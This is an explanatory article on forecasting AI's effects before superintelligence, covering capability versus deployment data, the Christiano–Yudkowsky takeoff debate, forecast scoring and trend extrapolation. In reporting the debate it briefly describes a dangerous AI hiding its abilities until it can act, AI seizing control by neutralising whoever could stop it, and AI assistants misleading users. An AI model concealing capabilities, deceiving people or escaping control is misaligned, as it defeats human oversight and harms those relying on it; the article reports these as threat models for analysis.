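# Forecasting the effects of AI in the years before superintelligence

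## What is being forecast

Forecasts of AI's early effects cover the pre-superintelligence period, the years between today's AI and the first superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, nobody has built such a system. These forecasts are predictions of what AI will be able to do during the period, how much people will use it, and what will change in the world as a result. They are broader than the better-known forecasts called timelines, which predict only when superintelligence, or a milestone on the way to it, will arrive. One such milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work.

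Both matter to anyone who has to plan now. A law that takes four years to draft, pass and enforce is of little use if superintelligence is two years off. If it is ten years off, the law will operate in a country that weaker AI may already have changed, perhaps with different people in power and different tools available to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted could solve many problems, but that people should not leave everything to it, because some problems will come before it does and some remedies only work in advance. An agreement to share power after AGI is one such remedy, since a party that already holds the advantage has little reason to sign.

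### Capability, deployment and effect

A forecast can be right about what AI can do (capability) and wrong about where people use it (deployment) or what changes as a result (effect). The three can differ widely, as they do for AI that writes software.

The usual measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The model behind the original ChatGPT had a time horizon of about 30 seconds on software tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

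Deployment has also moved fast, at least in technology companies. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's finance chief put the company's share above 90%. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code*, lists similar figures for about a dozen firms but warns against ranking them, because some count new code, others code that reached customers, and others anything an AI helped with. Google is also not a typical case of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households.

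The effects look much smaller. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 using records from a company whose software tracks engineers' work. Firms took up AI tools at different times, so the two economists could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. After a firm adopted coding agents, which carry out sizeable tasks with little supervision, its engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. Finished work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The extra code was held up at review, where colleagues took longer, commented more and asked for more revisions.

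Chen and Stratton could not attribute any significant change in employment to AI either. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total headcount, but for engineers alone a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible. Semafor cites a Stanford analysis that found employment among younger software developers had fallen 20% from its late-2022 peak. The two findings are compatible, because AI may not have caused the fall among younger developers, and a firm can hire fewer beginners while its total headcount stays level. The data on the 718 firms are also limited, because they stop in March 2026 and a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the tools.

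### Which change comes first

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. It is gradual if weaker AI has large effects first, and abrupt if it does not. Many writers call these "slow" and "fast" takeoffs. The researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both take superintelligence seriously, have long disagreed about which to expect.

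People who expect an abrupt takeoff usually expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. Developers improve their models by using more training compute, the computation that goes into making a model, and by finding algorithms that get the same result with less of it. Effective compute combines the two gains by multiplying them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that, as of early 2025, training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute was growing more than tenfold a year. If AI takes over the search for better algorithms, algorithms improve faster, the next model is better at the search, and algorithmic progress may speed up again.

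Forethought's essay *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) considers how much the world will have changed by then and sketches three possible paths. The paths are illustrative and can mix.

On the first path, a "silent" intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very fast progress. AGI arrives in a world much like the present one, with the same institutions making the decisions. A planner who knew this was coming would work on getting AI to do safety research, and perhaps on a coordinated slowdown to extend the critical months. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent AI could help with them.

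In the "turbocharged economy" scenario, widespread economic change comes before the intelligence explosion proper. AI systems take on larger and larger tasks across many industries, economic growth rises, some people become enormously rich and many lose their jobs. Research speeds up in every field but still needs humans. Society learns by trial and error how to live with autonomous AI agents. By the time the intelligence explosion begins, AI is a far bigger political issue than it is today, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may hold power. Useful work now would include legal and technical rules for AI agents of roughly human ability, and measures that keep a balance of power among people.

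In the path that Forethought calls "epistemics first", AI first changes how people find things out, make decisions and coordinate. It is built into the platforms through which people get their information. If this goes well, governments and companies understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large-scale agreements that now look hopeless become possible. If it goes badly, people's own AI assistants mislead them. Someone planning for this path would prepare for ambitious cooperation, look for ways to measure which tools deserve trust, and avoid plans that depend on today's ways of making decisions.

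Why not simply prepare for the silent path, given that it seems the most dangerous? The essay gives two arguments for doing so. AGI may come too quickly for other technologies to develop and spread first; and because few people would be paying attention in such a world, each person's work would count for more. Forethought finds neither very convincing. Today's systems already seem close to the kind that could transform things, technology rarely advances in large jumps, and people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. As for leverage, the essay sees extra leverage on some of the other paths too, partly because people alive before the first big change are the only ones who can shape it. (Forethought also holds that earlier changes are easier to predict.)

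The reply about jumps is weaker than it looks, because it supports only the view that capable systems will exist before AGI. Whether those systems will have time to change anything depends on how quickly they are deployed and take effect, and the evidence on that is mixed. The share of Google's code written by AI tripled in about eighteen months, but the firms that Chen and Stratton studied produced little more finished software with their agents. Forethought is more confident that the order of changes matters than in any guess about that order.

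Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI's share of the gain is also uncertain because the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, as Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Still, fast change inside an AI company alongside small change in ordinary firms is roughly how the silent path would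 begin, though a gradual takeoff could look the same for a year or two while firms rearrange their work around the new tools.

### How to read and score a forecast

The simplest forecast is a probability that a statement will turn out true. For a date or a quantity, the forecaster spreads probability over a range of values. The median is the value with half the probability on either side of it. An 80% interval leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the probability, so if the forecaster's probabilities are accurate, the true value should fall outside such intervals about one time in five.

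A real example comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly updates its timelines. Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, which it defines as AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's update for the second quarter of 2026, one of its three forecasters gave a 60% probability that this would arrive by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. (The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, which the forecaster thought too confident.) The forecaster's median is therefore before January 2030, while the upper end of the 80% interval is after January 2035. Forecasts of dates are often lopsided in this way because an event cannot arrive earlier than now but can be delayed by decades. Growth in computing power and in the number of researchers is also slower in the later years, according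 to an exchange on the project's blog. A reader who remembers only "before 2030" misses the 20% chance that the wait is longer than eight years.

Those figures are also a conditional forecast, because the group assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it. Suppose a reader thinks this assumption has a 70% chance of holding, and gives the Automated Coder only a 30% chance of arriving by January 2030 if development is slowed. The reader's overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%, or 51%. The assumption could well fail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary slowdown by all leading developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, and President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it.

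Two people may give different dates for AGI only because they define it differently. In its charts, the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than matching skilled humans.

A forecast can be scored only after its question is resolved, meaning settled by a rule fixed in advance. In an invented example, Ana and Ben forecast whether at least half the firms in a national business survey will report using AI agents in its 2028 edition. Ana says 80% and Ben says 55%, and the published figure will settle the question. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

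| | Survey shows half or more | Survey shows less than half |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (80%) | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| Ben (55%) | 0.45² ≈ 0.20 | 0.55² ≈ 0.30 |

Because the errors are squared, Ana gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes. If that is 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she instead said 100% or 60%, she would expect a worse score of 0.20. A single question is little evidence of skill, because Ben beats Ana whenever the survey comes in low, even if 80% was the sensible estimate. It takes many questions to separate skill from luck, and a superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accuracy over many of them in forecasting tournaments.

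Many of the most important milestones do not fit this scheme. No company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI and publish its choice, so forecasts of the Automated Coder cannot be resolved cleanly. Forecasters instead use quantities they can estimate, such as time horizon or coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. These estimates also have wide confidence intervals. Lee notes that METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the ends of that interval are about fifteen months of progress apart.

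Forecasters' medians also change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Forecasters should revise their forecasts on new evidence, but a shift of well over a year in one quarter suggests that any single date should be treated as tentative.

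### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has already passed several milestones that once looked distant. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

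OpenAI and Google have released data on their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculates from these data that the systems succeed 80% of the time in everyday work only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. This is consistent with the claim about tasks of a few days, because a system can complete some long tasks and still fail too often on short ones to reach 80%.

AI models also lag in judgement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results, from a set of tests that now includes longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. The models also scored philosophical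 arguments less well than people did. Humans still direct the research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Automated Coder, AGI and superintelligence do not exist yet.

Disagreement about how far away superintelligence is has sharpened since the summer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027, but that most people who worry about extreme risks from AI think those risks are a few years away rather than a few months. If Kokotajlo is right, firms like the 718 in Chen and Stratton's study have little time to clear their bottlenecks before the intelligence explosion.

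## How much changes before superintelligence

An older dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky includes the question of whether ordinary firms will have time to absorb AI before an intelligence explosion. They disagree more about the years before superintelligence than about what it would do. Christiano expects weaker AI to have already transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrives, while Yudkowsky expects the world to look much as it does now until very shortly before then.

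### Christiano's argument from cruder versions

Christiano based the case for gradual change on two premises in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. The first is that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody usually builds it first. The second is that a somewhat cruder AGI would have nearly as large an effect as the full thing, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both premises hold, a weaker system will already have changed the world enormously before anyone builds the most powerful one. Christiano expected AI that can raise growth to perhaps 50% a year to arrive before AI that can double world output in a year, probably by a matter of years.

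Much of the argument rests on incentives. If some general ability makes AI far more useful, companies will build it in as early as they can, even if it makes their systems slower or more expensive. If investors would spend some sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worth spending half that sum on a system that would only transform the economy, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. A sudden leap could happen only if everyone missed that opportunity. Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, arguing that mediocre versions should come before great ones. He thought the history of technology supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

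Christiano still gave an abrupt takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a blogger's account of the dispute.

### The four-year test

Christiano proposed a way to check the claim. By his test, takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires steady growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1), while doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years.

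Growth can be uneven and still pass the test. Growth of 5%, 12%, 25% and 40% in successive years passes because it multiplies output by 2.06. Three years of 4% followed by one of 100% would fail, even though output more than doubles over the four years, because the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins.

A failure may have precedents. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of world output since prehistory for any doubling in n years that came without an earlier doubling in 4n years or fewer. He found two apparent cases, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in 4,000 years or fewer. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or fewer.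 The second case is less clear because the records are sparse.

These data are shaky, because estimates for such early periods come largely from guesses about population and an assumption that output per person hardly changed. The doubling that ended in 3000 BC followed one that took 6,000 years, six times as long. The test allows a ratio of four, so a modest revision could bring this one within the limit. Christiano had chosen four because he believed nothing in history had exceeded it. He accepted that this was probably wrong, though he expected better data to show a smaller jump. Even so, the arrival of farming was one of the largest economic changes ever and may well have failed the test, so history does not rule out an abrupt takeoff.

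### Yudkowsky's case for a sharp break

Yudkowsky first objected to the word "slow". Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange that begins with a section-by-section reply to the essay. He argued that the effects come sooner only relative to superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they also expect the large effects later, counting from today. The complaint about the wording is fair, but it does not rebut Christiano's claim about the order of events.

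The main disagreement is about Christiano's second premise. Yudkowsky grants that some earlier system will always turn out, in hindsight, to have had most of the parts, but he denies that most of the parts bring most of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not slightly slower aircraft. He also says that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. The Amazon example is weak, because a slightly worse shop loses its customers to a better one, whereas a slightly worse AI that comes first has no better rival. The Wright brothers are a better example, because an aircraft has to cross a threshold before it is useful.

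Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a threshold like that of a nuclear chain reaction, so that one system's improvements die out while a barely better system's improvements lead to more and more improvements. In a pile of uranium, each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each one causes. At a factor of 0.999, a chain reaction shrinks to about 37% of its size after 1,000 rounds and to almost nothing after 10,000. At 1.001, it grows 2.7-fold after 1,000 rounds and about 22,000-fold after 10,000. The first reactor, built in Chicago, was still just below a factor of 1 an hour before it reached that level, and it had no practical use until then.

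Christiano replied that there were excellent arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to cause a jump, but that he had seen none nearly as strong for AI. AI research also differs from a pile of uranium because people are already pushing it forward quickly. AI's contribution adds to theirs and overtakes it at about the point where AI is as productive as they are. Christiano suggested that once AI has doubled the pace of the whole field, the pace might double again in six months, and again in another three.

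That reply is a good argument against a takeoff lasting hours or days, but it creates a problem for the four-year test. If the intervals keep halving, the whole sequence ends about a year after the first doubling of pace, which leaves no room for a four-year doubling of output. The large economic effects would have to come well before AI doubles the speed of research. Yet METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were already improving nearly twice as fast as before, and attributed the speed-up mostly to AI. Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of research progress, and Anthropic is only one company, whereas Christiano meant the whole field. But if AI is close to doubling the speed of research across the field, the economic effects are coming later than the four-year test requires.

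### Chimpanzees, regulators and secrets

Yudkowsky's other favourite precedent is human evolution. Alexander notes that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human both roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. If AI develops the same way, developers may scale up their models several times with modest results, then scale up once more and get something that can take over the world.

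Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill in science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for such changes and would adopt them at once. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build reactors. On this argument, a small change to some designs brings competence in a huge range of fields, and AI developers could come across such a design.

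This shows that such a leap is possible, but it is weak evidence about whether developers will make it before less general systems have spread through the economy. Alexander was persuaded that the analogy deserves little weight. Events since 2021 also fit Christiano's view better on this point. AI became useful for programming while still failing at much else, and time horizons have lengthened step by step over a series of models. People who expect an abrupt takeoff can reply that they always expected the break to come later, at the intelligence explosion.

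Yudkowsky also argued that even if AI improves smoothly, institutions can keep the improvement out of the growth figures. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time it took to release one went on bureaucracy. An AI that could build houses cheaply would run into the rules that already stop people from building them. He thought the most likely outcome was that growth would stay at around 5% a year until an AI arrived that didn't need anyone's permission, and that everyone would then die. A dangerous AI would also have a reason to hide its abilities until it could act on them, which would keep the visible effects small for longer.

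Christiano listed things that AI could improve without a revolution in government, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He said some countries might refuse to build, but the whole world was unlikely to. Yudkowsky's argument here has held up better so far than his others, though regulators are only part of the reason. Code review was the bottleneck in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

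They also disagreed about how the AI industry works. Christiano thinks large jumps happen where few people are looking. He thinks DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the trend because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers and small teams, and that nobody can do the same to an industry that has already invested trillions. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive prototype may come from outside the area where most of the money is going. The Wright Flyer was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. This part of the argument is very hard to settle in advance, because how crowded a field is depends on where one draws its boundaries, and after the event one can always draw them around the few people who succeeded.

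Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on. Christiano suggested a year in which world output grew by 10%, which he thought very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to reach, and said that if it happened and AI was clearly the cause, it would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. One difficulty was that Yudkowsky could not win the bet until the world ended, and they did not agree on terms that day.

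### What AI revenue says so far

In 2023 Christiano tried to get an earlier prediction from the abrupt view by looking at revenue. General AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive on the gradual view, and less on the abrupt view, though nobody had said how much less. Christiano suggested a range from $10 million a year, which he compared to ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

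Suppose that someone who expects an abrupt takeoff spreads probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so that takeoff is equally likely in each of the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion. When revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps have passed. The probability of getting that far without one was 4/6 on the abrupt view and 1 on the gradual view, so the odds in favour of the gradual view should be multiplied by 3/2. At $100 billion, four steps have passed, the probability on the abrupt view is 2/6, and the factor is 3. For yearly revenue of R dollars, the factor is 6/(13 − log₁₀R).

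Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023. It has since passed $100 billion a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of about $68 billion. Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at about $10 billion, a yearly rate of $40 billion. Together that makes $108 billion and a factor of 3.05. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gives a later and higher figure for OpenAI of $50 billion a year at the end of November, which it gets by projecting recent usage over a year. That raises the total to $118 billion and the factor to 3.1.

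More accurate revenue figures would not change the factor much. The $108 billion total leaves out Google and every other developer. It may also be too high, since Anthropic has historically counted all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, including the part the partners keep, as Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* explains. If the true total were half that, the factor would be 2.6, and if it were double, the factor would be 3.6. The upper limit matters more. Christiano was willing to raise it to $100 trillion, which makes the test more lenient toward the abrupt view.

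| Yearly AI revenue with no takeoff | Factor favouring the gradual view, if the range ends at $10 trillion | Factor if the range ends at $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's guess for 2023) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $108 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI, third quarter of 2026) | 3.05 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |
| $10 trillion | abrupt view ruled out | 7 |

A person who started at even odds and accepted the first version would now give the gradual view a probability of about 75%. Someone who had already made the 2023 adjustment would only need to apply a further factor of two.

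The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the whole procedure. He considers language models a different kind of software, not an early form of AGI, so his view of takeoff implies nothing about their revenue. He made a comparison with the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium. He said it would be wrong to assign the law an even spread of possible half-lives and then penalize it for giving the true one a low probability. To forecast AI revenue, Byrnes would look at what the systems can do and how large the markets are. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and crude translation software had existed since the 1990s. He argued that nobody sensible would have expected revenue from AI short of AGI to stay below $1 billion forever, so passing that mark was no surprise on either view.

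Christiano answered that a view about takeoff has to include a view about revenue, even if a view about AGI does not. If systems short of AGI transform the world first, takeoff was gradual, whatever one thinks of those systems. Anyone who expects an abrupt takeoff must therefore expect the effects of those systems to level off, or expect AGI to come before the effects can grow. Byrnes suggested that AI short of AGI might end up about as important as the internet and then plateau. Christiano asked what principle would make $1 trillion a year possible and $10 trillion impossible.

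Both have a point, and their disagreement depends on how believers in abrupt takeoff originally spread their probability. If a believer had always expected revenue of at least $100 billion, and had spread probability evenly from there to $10 trillion, the present $108 billion counts against the abrupt view by a factor of only 1.02. Some evidence suggests that this is closer to what such people thought. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if ten years passed in which AI was a big deal but there was no AGI. His examples of what such AI might include were self-driving cars, much better coding tools and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. The factor of 3 therefore applies to a position that few people held. Christiano's claim about the next two steps still holds, because revenue of several trillion dollars a year would count against every version of the abrupt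 view except those that extend the range upwards.

Yudkowsky did commit himself on one point in 2021, when he said that a future Christiano described sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. In that future, AI companies' valuations soar, investors put trillions into AI largely in the hope of later profit, and revenues are probably in the trillions too. The investment has largely happened. OpenAI has about $750 billion in computing commitments to the end of the decade, and Anthropic has disclosed spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Revenue is still at most a tenth of what Christiano described, and it may not keep rising smoothly, since Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat for the two months to the end of November.

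Other evidence favors an abrupt takeoff, and Christiano identified it in advance. He and Yudkowsky had bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that a win for AI might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social obstacles limit takeoff more than the steady scaling of models does. Language models reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and a comment under the post called this close to a win for Yudkowsky, but doubted that it met the exact terms. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds of an abrupt takeoff by about 2.3, which cancels most of the factor of 3 from revenue. Neither number is reliable. But AI has become much more capable than most people expected in 2021 without a matching effect on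 the economy, and revenue figures alone don't show this.

### Kokotajlo's case against measuring output

Kokotajlo thinks world output is the wrong measure both for dating AI milestones and for describing takeoff. He argues that planners should focus instead on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen well before any visible catastrophe, for instance when a company deploys a system it can no longer control.

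Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but they may depend on different capabilities, and each comes some time after the capabilities it depends on. AI has to spread through thousands of industries to speed up growth, whereas it may be able to take control just by neutralising whoever could stop it. Kokotajlo concludes that the two events could be years apart and that the point of no return will probably come first, though he allows that it could come during or after the acceleration.

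Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and much of the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse it. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on one analogy, and this one has an obvious weakness because the conquerors were people backed by states and they took centuries. But it shows that control of the world can change hands without a visible change in economic growth.

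He would judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how far people take the risk seriously, how varied the AI systems are, whether several groups hold comparable power, and how strange the world has become. A takeoff could be slow on these criteria and still fail the four-year test if AI takes years to spread. The criteria are closer to what a government would want to know, but they are much harder to score than a doubling of output.

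Christiano was not persuaded. He expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that a company can deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one exists. This claim is more about how quickly AI spreads than about AI itself, and the evidence from ordinary firms up to 2026 does not yet support it. Either way, Kokotajlo seems right in his narrower conclusion that normal growth is poor evidence that there is still time to act.

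### Davidson's estimate of the final stretch

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoided the problem of output by measuring capability. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could readily automate all of them. This measure includes tasks AI could readily automate even if no one has deployed it to do them.

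The model behind the estimate assumes continuous progress. Davidson's best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times the effective compute of the first. Closing that gap takes 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, four years if it grows tenfold, and two if it grows a hundredfold, which Davidson thought possible once AI was speeding up the research. The gap could be much smaller. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger, trained on three times the data, needs only about ten times the compute. The gap could also be larger, because AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others. Machines have perhaps taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that are far from able to automate the rest.

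Davidson gave the following probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, and described them as still in flux.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research and development | Whole economy, if AGI is much easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

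The stretch is shorter for the whole economy because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research first. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own improvement. The last column uses a lower median training requirement for AGI, 10^31 arithmetic operations instead of 10^36, both with 2020 algorithms. Davidson thought AGI was unlikely before 2030. If it does come by then, the requirement was probably well below 10^36, and the last column is more relevant.

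These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they help separate AI's capability from its use, which the original dispute conflated. Capability can improve smoothly and still go from 20% of tasks to all of them in under a year. Use would lag behind. If people kept control of the AI, Davidson expected deployment to take about ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. So Christiano could be right that cruder systems come first, and the world could still fail his test because nobody had time to use them. Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity would arrive before AI's yearly economic impact, excluding AI research, reached $3 trillion.

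### No doubling by 2026

As of December 2026, world output has not doubled in four years or in one. This rules out very little, because the test can be settled only once a fast doubling begins or a four-year doubling is complete, and both sides expected growth of around 3% while AI was still weak. Normal growth today therefore doesn't favor Yudkowsky's view, nor does it show that takeoff is far off, since he expects growth to stay normal until the end.

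Because growth has not yet sped up, the result of Christiano's test depends on when superintelligence arrives. If output grows 3% in both 2025 and 2026, a four-year doubling that finishes at the end of 2028 needs growth of about 37% in each of the next two years. Finishing at the end of 2029 needs about 25% a year for three years, and finishing at the end of 2030 needs 19% a year for four. The current figures show no sign that such growth is about to start. Anyone who expects superintelligence to double output within a year before the end of the decade should therefore expect an abrupt takeoff by Christiano's test, even if every step in AI's abilities along the way was small. For someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s, the absence of a doubling so far is hardly evidence of an abrupt takeoff.

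If the gradual view is right, two signs should appear well before either doubling is complete. AI revenue should pass $1 trillion a year, and world output should grow by 10% in a single year because of AI.

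## Forecasting what AI will be able to do, and when

Most forecasters who put a date on superintelligence, or on an earlier milestone, extend a trend. They choose a quantity that rises as AI improves, estimate how fast it is rising, and decide what value it will have when the milestone is reached. If the quantity doubles every T months, the wait is T × log₂(end value ÷ present value). For example, a quantity that doubles every six months takes three doublings, or 18 months, to rise from 10 to 80.

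Errors in the three inputs move the forecast date by different amounts. An error of a factor of two in the present value or the end value moves the date by one doubling time, while the same error in the doubling time doubles or halves the whole wait.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published for the AI Futures Project in August 2026, estimates in three ways when the Automated Coder will arrive, using time horizon, coding uplift and the revenue of AI companies. The first version of their model, introduced in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), used only time horizon.

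Each method estimates how much effective compute the Automated Coder will need. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute until it reaches that level. METR (2025) compares two models' effective compute by how much more compute the older one would have needed to match the newer one without better algorithms. The AI Futures Project tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. In its model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August the group estimated that the index was at 161 and growing by 15 points a year.

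### Time horizon

METR has measured time horizons for many models, so forecasters can extend the trend until the horizon is long enough for AI to replace software engineers. *Q1 2026 timelines update* puts the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months and lowers the required horizon from three years to one.

In May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would require another 9.3 doublings. If each takes four months, that would take 37 months, until the middle of 2029. Keeping the old target of three working years would add only six months. At a 50% success rate, the same calculation starts from the 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026 and gives the summer of 2028.

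The doubling time matters more. METR's original estimate was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised figures, puts it at about three and a half months for more recent models. The same 9.3 doublings would take more than five years at the first rate and less than three at the second. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found that on three of them, including time horizon, progress had sped up since 2023. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

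If the doubling time has shortened once, it may keep shortening. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings would take 25 months instead of 37. The horizon would also pass every finite length within 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so even requiring a horizon of a thousand years would not delay the milestone much. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much the doubling time will shorten, and a few years of data cannot settle the question.

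The AI Futures Project considers this one of the method's two big weaknesses. The other is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. A system might complete well-specified year-long tasks and still be unable to decide what is worth building.

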